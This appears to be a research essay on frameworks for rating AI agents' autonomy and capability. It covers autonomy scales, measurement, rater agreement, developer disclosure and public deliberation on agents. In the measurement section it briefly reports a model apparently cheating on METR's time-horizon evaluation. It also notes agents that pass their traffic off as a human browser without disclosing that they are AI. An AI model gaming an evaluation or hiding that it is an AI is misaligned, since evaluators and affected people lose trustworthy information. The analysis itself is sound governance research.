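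Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix in effect adds ranks, although they don't total their profiles. A step from a simulated to a mediated environment counts the same as a step from constrained to intermediate impact. As a result, E.3 could cover a robot vacuum cleaner, an adviser whose recommendations permanently change how a hospital runs, and a program with complete control of a video game. Few regulators would want the same rules for all three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and say its weightings may need adjustment for particular uses.

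The generality scale depends on what it means for an agent to "master" a task, which the scale doesn't define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, suggest borrowing from behavioural research, which looks at how accurate a learner is and how often the learner reaches that accuracy. A booking agent might count as having mastered rescheduling if it gets 95% of requests right each week for ten weeks in a row. Without such a threshold, a developer could tell customers that its agent has mastered many fields and tell the regulator that it has mastered only one.

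The autonomy scale has a similar gap because it refers to "tasks" without saying which ones. A spam filter that sorts mail unsupervised does all of its tasks without oversight, so a literal reading of the scale puts it at A.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against that level, although the filter's narrow powers may meet their exception. The scale also combines separate properties into a single measure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts their definition of an agent but treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional, depending on factors that include self-direction, self-sufficiency and the setting. The booking agent, for example, may be self-sufficient because it finishes the job without help, yet have no say in what the job is.

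Goal complexity can be a misleading guide to good behaviour. A goal with a constraint is more complex than the same goal without one, so an agent that seeks an early appointment while holding only one slot has a more complex goal than an agent that holds as many as it likes. If the difference were large enough to raise the considerate agent's rating, the regulator would expect that agent to be harder to verify, even though the clinic can easily check the one-slot limit.

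People who adopt the framework may also simplify it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts all four dimensions but describes efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment. This description omits how consequential the environment is, which matters most to the people affected. An agent that reorders a music playlist could then score the same as one that reorders a surgical waiting list.

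### Attempts at measurement

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest some ways to replace a rater's judgement with measurement. For the impact half of efficacy they suggest *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory that expresses how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In symbols, with *A* for the agent's actions and *S* for the later state it observes, empowerment is the largest possible value of

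I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*).

H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the agent can request any of four slots and always gets the one it requests. Its action then determines which of the four outcomes occurs, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the clinic instead allocates slots at random, the request gives no information about the outcome, and empowerment is zero.

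Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with constrained impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact at 0.67 or above. But empowerment is measured in bits and can exceed 1, so someone must first choose a maximum to divide by, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't name one. Empowerment also doesn't measure how much an outcome matters. Choosing freely among 1,024 colours for a web page counts as 10 bits, while deciding whether to cancel a patient's operation counts as 1.

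*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) shows that researchers can at least estimate empowerment from the text that agents produce and receive as they work, and it uses the estimate as a sign of general capability. The theoretical support for this assumes that rewards are spread uniformly across the states an agent could reach, so that greater influence means greater expected success. That assumption may be reasonable for a test of ability, but it is a poor one for a regulator, who must pay more attention to some outcomes than to others.

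They suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the plan an agent can carry out, compared with the effort a person would need for the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developed a measure of this kind called the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, and models soon became too capable for those tasks to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert presents this as a case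 of a model cheating.

How long a task takes is an imperfect measure of its complexity. Phoning forty clinics to ask for their next free date takes a person all day, but it only repeats one simple step. Choosing between two treatments can take ten minutes yet involve several conflicting aims.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also relate their levels to the theory of computation, matching simple goals with problems that a computer can solve efficiently and GC.5 with undecidable problems, which no single procedure can solve in every case. This gives a rater little help, because the theory classifies general problems by how the work grows as the input grows, whereas the rater has to assess one agent and one goal. The four ratings are therefore structured opinions for now, rather than measurements, and two careful people may disagree by a level or more.

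### Grading autonomy by the user's role

An alternative scheme rates only autonomy, based on the user's role rather than the agent's. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five roles for the user.

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on demand.
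- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads but asks for advice and preferences. The user may have no direct way to take control.
- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone or needs consent for a consequential action.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

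To show that these are design choices, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. At L1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what she finds. At L5 the agent delivers a finished report. A highly capable agent can thus have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a weak one can have a lot, like a program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day in the background. The A levels are less clear about this because they are defined by what a system "can" do alone, which might refer to its ability or its permissions.

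The role scale describes the user's control in more practical terms than a rating of A.4, which doesn't show whether she can edit the agent's plan, pause the agent or only switch it off. The role scale also draws attention to weak forms of control, such as when an approver clicks "yes" without reading, a danger that Feng and colleagues discuss.

However, this scale does not capture the change in the booking agent. The user starts as an approver because the agent needs her approval for each booking. After she allows payments under $200, the agent still asks her about more expensive appointments, so she remains an approver and the agent stays at L4. It reaches L5 only if she can no longer intervene at all. A simpler scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does capture the change. As Lassiter and Bent describe it, a system may only recommend actions, act if a person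 approves, act unless a person stops it, or act with no human involvement. For appointments under $200, the booking agent moves from the second position to the third if the user can still stop a booking, and otherwise to the fourth.

More seriously, the role scale leaves out everyone except the user. The patient who loses Tuesday's appointment to someone else's agent isn't even an observer, since she can neither read its log nor switch it off. The scale also doesn't show how much is at stake where an agent acts, which efficacy does reflect, despite its faults. An agent that holds three slots at a clinic and one that adjusts the lights at home can both be at L4. This matters for rules based on the role scale alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher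 levels. Feng and colleagues themselves give a reason for caution, pointing out that an agent that can make money after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

The two scales don't match exactly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included only systems with at least intermediate autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, and treated intermediate autonomy as equivalent to L2. But the booking agent has intermediate autonomy even before it is allowed to pay, and its user is already an approver, which is L4. A law that set its threshold on one scale would cover different agents from a law that used the other.

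### Why a profile belongs to a deployment

The booking agent's profile changed while its model stayed the same, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect to be common. Giving a model tools can increase its efficacy, and adding memory lets it pursue goals that take longer. Moving an agent to a different environment can change its profile even if its software is identical. A profile of "Claude" or "GPT" would therefore be incomplete without a list of the agent's tools, permissions and environment.

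For example, Staufer and colleagues rate OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4. It asks for approval at sensitive points, such as a shop's checkout, but they warn that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions, since the same chat window also answers ordinary questions. Perplexity's Comet, an AI-driven web browser, carries on by itself once started, and they rate it L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 while a business designs them, then run at L5 when an event such as a change in a database triggers them. Staufer and colleagues based these ratings on public documents and emails with developers, and did not test how the agents behave.

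Users also affect an agent's level of autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, including many with the company's coding agent. Experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Two people can therefore give the same software different amounts of freedom. Feng and colleagues' definition doesn't account for this because it is based on the level of involvement the developer designed for.

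If every user's settings produce a different profile, a regulator can't collect them all. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which might avoid this problem. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of its behaviour to an outside body, which would run its own tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the body had reviewed the change, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

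In the proposed test, an evaluator first runs the agent with no human help and rates it L5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. The flaw is that an agent that never asks for help but often gets things wrong would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though in use it would act alone and make mistakes. Evaluators would need to record separately whether the agent stops when it should.

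Using a maximum is still a good idea and would work for all four dimensions. The developer of the booking agent would file the agent's profile with every available permission switched on, which would be A.4 or higher, even if most users never let it pay. This would overstate the risk from cautious users' agents. The alternative in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper is to reappraise each deployment regularly, but a yearly review could easily miss a setting that a user can change in a few seconds.

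## Do common descriptions help non-specialists take part?

If a developer filed the booking agent's profile, the town would receive a line such as "A.4, E.3, GC.3, G.2". That line helps residents only if they can tell from it what the agent may do, different raters would produce the same line, and it is relevant to a decision, such as which agents a one-slot limit should cover. Nobody appears to have tested the four-part profile on any of these points. The available evidence comes from workshops in which citizens designed agents, from similar rating scales, and from the levels of driving automation, which engineers and regulators have used for about a decade.

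### Citizens designing agents

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in 2024 and 2025. The first two had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists, retirees and legal experts. Participants completed stories in which something extraordinary or awful had happened with an AI agent. They then built 14 models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and office supplies, and described the good and bad effects each agent might have on a community. The third workshop brought together 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-profit groups, who placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether each would work, and considered what government and industry would have to provide.

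In the first two workshops, the organisers couldn't assume that everyone meant the same thing by "agent" or "artificial intelligence", or agreed on whether a long series of if-then rules would count as AI. They therefore began with a short introduction to AI and agents, including good and bad examples. The organisers came from a computer science department and chose the examples themselves. They admit that they weren't objective and could have nudged participants towards their own views. Any standard vocabulary carries this risk, since somebody has to teach it before the discussion starts, and so do the briefing materials in deliberative polls.

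Still, 14 people with little technical vocabulary described agents they could imagine and what might go wrong with them. Turning their Play-Doh models into systems that an engineer could build was harder, and a common description might be most useful at that stage. But each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the models weren't there to correct the experts' interpretations. Schneiders and colleagues now think that participants should stay involved throughout. They don't report that anyone tested participants' understanding before or after the introduction, or that anyone has built one of the 14 agents.

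### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, first published its standard J3016 in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | At most, warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| **1** | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| **2** | Controls both steering and speed | Supervises at all times |
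| **3** | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
| **4** | Drives in certain conditions | Need not respond to a request to take over |
| **5** | Drives in all conditions | Need not drive at all |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* explains that up to Level 2, the human is always driving and fully accountable, whatever the car is doing. A simpler test, from the public guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

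The levels soon mattered in law. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reports that the US road safety agency adopted them, and that many states allowed cars up to Level 2 without formal regulation. A car's level could therefore determine whether a regulator examined it, but the manufacturer chose the level. Under the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do.

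Canellas and Haga also object that the levels describe what the car can do and leave the driver with whatever remains. At Level 2, the driver must watch a machine that rarely needs help, which research since the 1950s has shown people cannot do for long. When Walter Huang died in a Tesla in 2018, the company said the crash could only have happened because he wasn't paying attention. A standard that started from the driver's task might have led regulators to ask sooner whether anyone could do it, though a better label would not have made the task easier.

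*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is partly that engineers wrote the driving-automation standard for one another, and then everyone else began to use it. The paper draws on a workshop with seven experts and on advertisements and owners' manuals. Carmakers used the levels to promote their cars but left them out of the manuals. Some advertised "Level 2+", which suggests something close to Level 3 although the driver must still supervise. The standard describes its levels as nominal, meaning they name different kinds of system without ranking them, but people naturally read numbers from 0 to 5 as a ranking. Officials used the levels to explain automation to the public, but referred to specific features and requirements when they wrote rules.

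Surveys of drivers found widespread confusion about which cars can drive themselves. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of consumers in Europe thought self-driving cars were already on sale, at a time when nobody there could yet buy even a Level 3 car. Streetsblog California's *Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reports that most of the 4,000 car owners surveyed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research firm J.D. Power thought driver assistance made a car "fully automated" and "self-driving". Hope's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022) reports that understanding was still low a year later and may have fallen.

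These surveys don't show that the levels caused the confusion, since most drivers have probably never read the standard. An opinion piece, Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), calls the question asked of the 4,000 owners nonsense, because the survey judged their understanding of "self-driving" by a standard that rejects the term.

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, ran a better test in 2018, because they gave people the definitions. They showed 292 drivers either SAE's terms and definitions or a plainer set. For each type of automation, participants had to say which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the road, and responding in an emergency. The average score was 2.77 out of 4, while ticking boxes at random would give about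 2. People did best on the least and most automated types. Scores were higher with the plainer wording than with SAE's for two of the six types, lower for two, and about the same for the other two. The average for one plainer term, "conditional self-driving", was only 1.62. Its definition covered a car that drives itself only in some conditions, such as on highways, so respondents could reasonably expect to steer elsewhere. The participants were in their early sixties on average, so the scores may not hold for younger drivers.

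Seppelt and colleagues concluded that two categories, "driving" and "riding", might serve the public better than six. SAE moved some way in this direction in 2021, when it renamed Levels 1 and 2 "driver-support systems" and reserved "automated-driving systems" for Levels 3 to 5, according to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021).

Two categories, driving and riding, wouldn't be enough for agents, because the patient who loses an appointment to somebody else's agent is doing neither. But if people misread the middle of a one-dimensional scale about a familiar activity, even with its definitions in front of them, they are unlikely to do better with four scales about unfamiliar software. The booking agent's two ratings, A.3 and A.4, are both in that middle. Companies will probably advertise high ratings as achievements, as carmakers did, and a developer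 that rates its own agent can choose the rating that brings the least regulation.

### Whether raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 70% of agents and guessing would give 50%, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1.

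The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), in which three researchers scored the autonomy of ten agent applications by reading their source code. Their overall agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement, but 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for the agents' actions. Clinics and residents would have to work from product pages instead of code, so they would probably agree less.

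Ratings of work show a similar spread. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how far current systems could automate various tasks and how much human involvement each task needed. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement, even though each task had at least two raters and got extra reviews when ratings were far apart. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much work people had delegated to AI. They chose the same level only half the time, though they never differed by more than one level.

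A rating that is off by one level makes little difference to a researcher comparing browser agents with chatbots. The error is much more serious if a rule applies only from level 4 upwards, because two careful raters could disagree about whether the rule covers the same agent. The town would get more consistent results from a rule based on something people can count, such as the number of slots an agent holds.

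Annotators have agreed more often, but on easier tasks. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, the catalogue of 30 agents, had discrepancies in only 37 of its 1,350 entries, but the second annotator reviewed the first annotator's entries instead of rating the agents independently, and many entries record plain facts, such as where a company is incorporated. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers reached a kappa of 0.94, but they were classifying developers' written statements about the autonomy they would accept from AI, not the AI systems themselves.

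That study does show that levels can help people say where they would draw a line. Its 448 participants described how much autonomy they would accept in different parts of their work, and the researchers analysed what moved an answer from one level to the next. Lay people can express such preferences too. In *Attitudes Toward Four Levels of Self-Driving Technology Among Elderly Drivers*, older drivers rated descriptions of cars at Levels 2 to 5 and liked Level 2 best for safety, comfort and five other qualities. But stating a preference in a survey doesn't decide anything. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would tie a rating to permission to operate, but they are still a proposal. There seems to be no published case in which members of the public used a rating of an agent to change what it was allowed to do.

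### Conflicting definitions

Official bodies don't agree on which systems such a discussion should cover. ISO, the international standards organisation, defined an AI agent in its 2022 vocabulary as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This would include a simple script that books every available appointment. It would seem to exclude software that advises a thousand patients to phone the clinic and hold three slots each, though this could have much the same effect on the queue. The OECD's scale of autonomy includes systems that only make recommendations, but it covers AI systems in general, not just agents.

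Sources disagree on what "full autonomy" means, and the definition could determine whether a law has any effect. The OECD's highest position is a system that acts with no human involvement. Lassiter and Bent use a stricter definition, the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and write that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. Staufer and colleagues, who use Feng and colleagues' scale, place several existing products at its top level because users can do little more than watch. If the town banned "fully autonomous" booking agents, the ban would cover no current products under Lassiter and Bent's definition but could cover some already on sale under the other two.

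The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. They send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. On Feng and colleagues' scale, L2 means that the user and the agent plan and work together. A resident who read that an agent was "level 2" could therefore picture an assistant that works with its user when the rater meant one that acts alone and may not recognise when a task is beyond it.

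### What developers disclose

A well-designed description is useless if nobody can fill it in. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the index, reports that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The latest edition, by Staufer and colleagues, records information up to 31 December 2025, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's Dots.

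*The 2025 AI Agent Index* has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall (17%) and 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* still gives an earlier count of 198 empty fields.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
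|---|---|
| **Business workflow agents** | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| **Browser agents** | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| **Chat agents** | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document on safety and evaluation. Many companies document only the underlying model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

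A company with an empty field may have done testing that it didn't publish or that the team couldn't find. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The gaps affect some parts of a profile more than others. Staufer and colleagues were able to rate autonomy from public documents, and a rater could learn a good deal about efficacy from published lists of tools. A resident could therefore often find out what an agent can do, but seldom how well it behaves while doing it.

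People affected by agents may not know they are dealing with one. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six used technical identifiers that make their traffic look like it comes from a person's web browser. A clinic would struggle to count how many of its held slots belonged to agents.

### The choice of dimensions

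Even if developers published everything the profile requires, the town would not know who profited from each booking agent or which patients it made wait longer. It would know only how independent, powerful, sophisticated and versatile the agent was. The profile would not name the agent's principal, although autonomy is defined in relation to one. An agent working for a patient could therefore have the same ratings as one working for a company that resells appointments. Experts chose these dimensions, and residents who accepted them as the agenda could debate whether an agent is at A.3 or A.4 without asking whom it works for.

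Lund and Teel (2026) argue in *AI Literacy* that AI education has a similar bias. They examined four frameworks for teaching people about AI, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four concentrate on using AI well and checking its output, and none gives substantial attention to taking part in its governance. Lund and Teel attribute this to the interests of the institutions that write such courses, which they say are typically the ones that build AI systems. That explanation fits their own examples badly, since the Department of Labor and UNESCO don't sell AI products. A simpler explanation is that skills in using AI are easier to teach and assess than skills in influencing how it is governed.

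Despite this objection, the technical dimensions can be useful. A resident who wants to know whether an agent can spend money without permission is asking about its autonomy and efficacy. Efficacy also partly accounts for harm, but it doesn't identify who gains or loses from the changes an agent makes.

Other kinds of description address power directly. In *Participatory AI*, Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) argue that participation needs a clear target, such as a particular model, regulation or deployment that public input could change. They recommend the Democracy Levels framework, which, like Arnstein's ladder, rates how much decision-making power an authority has handed over. Because the framework rates only the decision-making process, residents could use it to learn whether their vote on booking agents would count, but not to learn anything about the agents themselves.

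### A description made for public debate

A description for residents could list the agent's permissions along with the facts about interests and power that the profile omits. The version below describes the invented booking agent. It is inferred from the evidence on cars, raters and disclosure, and nobody has tested it.

| Question | Answer for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| **Whom does it work for, and who makes money from it?** | It works for the patient, who pays its developer a monthly fee. |
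| **What can it do without asking?** | It can hold three slots, and confirm and pay for any appointment under $200. |
| **What does it do when others want the same thing?** | It keeps all three slots until its user chooses one, for up to three days. |
| **Who may lose, and would they know?** | Other patients may wait longer, but they can't see why. |
| **Who can change this?** | The developer can change the default, and the clinic can refuse second bookings. |
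| **What have outsiders checked?** | Nothing. |

The answers describe actions instead of levels, as officials did when they wrote rules for cars. This avoids the confusing middle of a scale, and two raters are more likely to agree that an agent can hold three slots than that it is at E.3. The third answer includes the slot-holding that the profile left out. The last shows that evidence is missing, which a rating would hide.

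Such a description is longer than four ratings, and a regulator with thousands of agents to sort would still need something shorter. For cars, Kim and colleagues suggest detailed categories for experts and a few clearly distinct driving modes, based on those categories, for everyone else. The developer has an interest in how the fourth question is answered, so the clinic and patients' groups should be able to add to the developer's answer. These six questions did not come from a public process either, so the first group of residents to use them should be free to replace them.

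A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign residents to three groups and give one the four ratings, another the six answers and the third only the developer's product page. They could then ask everyone what the agent would do in several situations, much as Seppelt and colleagues asked drivers which tasks they would still perform. Each group could also draft a rule for the clinic. If the groups understood the agent equally well and wrote much the same rule, the town could do without a special description.

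## What do people want from AI agents when they are asked?

Since 2024, researchers have asked a few thousand people in several countries about AI agents, and the answers are fairly consistent. Most respondents want an agent to check with its user before it does anything risky. Their views on how an agent should treat people other than its user are much less clear, mainly because few of the questions were about that.

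### How a deliberative poll works

Much of the evidence comes from *deliberative polls*, which survey a representative sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. He directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several of these polls on AI with Meta.

1. Polling firms recruit a sample that resembles the country's population. The organisers help with equipment, internet access and childcare, so that people who lack them can still take part.
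2. Everyone answers a first survey.
3. Participants receive a briefing that sets out several proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee vets it beforehand.
4. Participants discuss the proposals by video in groups of eight to ten. Software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to speak, intervenes if somebody is rude and moves the group through the agenda.
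5. Each group writes questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answers in a session for everyone.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A control group answers both surveys but takes no part in the event.

The control group is necessary because opinions also change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a one-slot limit rose from 40% to 60% among participants, while news stories about booking agents raised it from 40% to 45% in the control group. Deliberation would then account for 15 of the 20 points.

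An ordinary survey ends after the second step. In November 2025 the lab and Meta polled 319 Americans on AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Only 46% could identify an accurate description of AI wearables at the start, compared with 60% at the end. An ordinary survey would therefore have asked for opinions about the glasses when most of the group didn't know what such devices were. It also couldn't have shown which opinions people keep after hearing the other side. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which involved 1,545 people in four countries, the views of people who used AI and people who didn't generally moved closer together, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024).

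A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so its results depend heavily on who chooses the briefing and the experts. Participants also learn some things better than others. After the glasses forum, 79% of the Americans could identify a description of "frontier AI", up from 51%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. One in five agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

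Many people also drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a poll in which 1,068 people answered the first survey and 271 completed the survey after deliberation, though some of the others were in the control group. Those who stay may be unusually patient or interested in AI, even if their ages and education match those of the country's population.

### Asking before acting

The first *Industry-Wide Forum*, a deliberative poll about agents, took place in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalising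 an action.

The booking agent handles both medical and financial tasks. Going by these answers, participants would probably have accepted it while it asked its user to confirm and pay for each appointment, and would have been warier once it could spend up to $200 by itself. But requiring the user's approval protects only her. An agent that asks before every booking can still hold three slots while it waits for her answer, without the approval of the patients behind her in the queue.

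Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were interacting with an agent. Knowing this would benefit a clinic receptionist dealing with an agent as much as it would a user. Most developers in the AI Agent Index had published no evidence that their agents identify themselves as agents by default.

Participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, and wanted the agent to ask its user about norms instead of inferring them from her location or language. Asking avoids crude stereotypes, but a queueing norm affects everyone in the queue, and a user who wants an early appointment is a poor judge of whether holding three appointment slots is acceptable locally. The agent would learn what she thinks the norm is, or what she would like it to be, which may differ from the actual norm.

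Both summaries of the forum describe these results without percentages. "Caution" could mean that 55% of people opposed a use or that 90% did, and a developer choosing a default would want to know which. *People Shaping AI* quotes Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, on plans for a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider scope. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, an invitation to a July 2026 symposium, still listed only the 2025 forum.

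An earlier Meta forum, held in October 2024, covered agents in more detail. In India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, 887 people considered nineteen proposals, and another 1,033 formed a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the forum as five independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately.

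One set of proposals concerned an agent's memory of what its user has done and liked. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants preferred making active choices about this memory to having the agent remember by default or ask only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to be open about the tasks they complete. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

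Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as broad support for personalised AI with suitable guardrails. CDDRL's summary puts more emphasis on consent and on people's discomfort with agents that complete tasks in ways they can't see. Both readings fit the answers, since people supported an agent that remembers them on condition that they control what it remembers. A company that quoted the support without the condition would be claiming public backing for a product the public had not approved.

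The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, runs the *Global Dialogues*, a series of online surveys on a platform called Remesh. It designed the sixth round with the Industry-Wide Forum in 2025. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives early findings from more than a thousand people. In high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting, even if this makes it slower. Among people who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes a mistake. Three quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important.

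Naming a drawback makes the main question more informative, because almost anyone would accept a safeguard that had none. The sample is the weak point, because the post on the sixth round doesn't explain how the project recruited people or how many came from each country. The Collective Intelligence Project says that a later round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries (an average of 16 per country), is not a nationally representative poll. The eight-in-ten figure is large enough to hold up despite a fair amount of bias in the sample, but the project's comparisons between regions are less reliable. For example, its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that Asians have more trust in AI companies and less in government, while Europeans have the reverse.

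People sometimes prefer an agent that waits for instructions to one that asks for permission. Participants in the glasses forum rated three ways for the glasses to decide what to record. After deliberation, 86% of the Americans supported glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to, 46% supported glasses that work out what to record but ask first, and 16% supported glasses that watch all the time and record on their own initiative. The Global Dialogues question offered only an agent that asks and a faster one that doesn't, so respondents couldn't choose one that waits for instructions. The eight-in-ten figure therefore doesn't show that people want agents that constantly suggest things and request approval.

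People may also be happy to hand over the work but not the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life. How much they wanted to automate varied substantially between areas. People who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought it would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. The study argues that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which a single question about how much autonomy people want agents to have would not distinguish.

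### Who should decide about AI glasses

The glasses forum is more useful than the others on authority because participants were asked who should set the rules in public places, in workplaces and schools, and in private settings such as the home. Glasses create a conflict similar to the one booking agents create, since the wearer benefits and the people around her lose some privacy. A separate group of 261 people in India deliberated in Hindi on the same proposals, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published their answers. The table gives the percentage who supported each proposal after deliberation.

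| Who should decide | Public places, US | Public places, India | Work or school, US | Work or school, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | 67.9 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 61.0 |
| **The workplace or school** | not asked | not asked | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| **Governments** | 38.9 | 74.1 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| **Companies** | 23.9 | 53.3 | 34.1 | 55.5 |
| **The AI assistant** | 19.6 | 50.0 | 18.7 | 48.7 |
| **Nobody: no rules** | 24.3 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 36.8 |

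Participants rated each proposal separately and could support several, so the percentages measure approval and the columns add up to more than 100. At least 29.8% of the Americans supported both individuals and institutions deciding at work or school, since 80.4 and 49.4 add up to 129.8. Someone who supported both might want her employer to ban glasses in meetings and leave the rest to staff, but the forum didn't ask people how they would divide the authority or who should prevail in a dispute.

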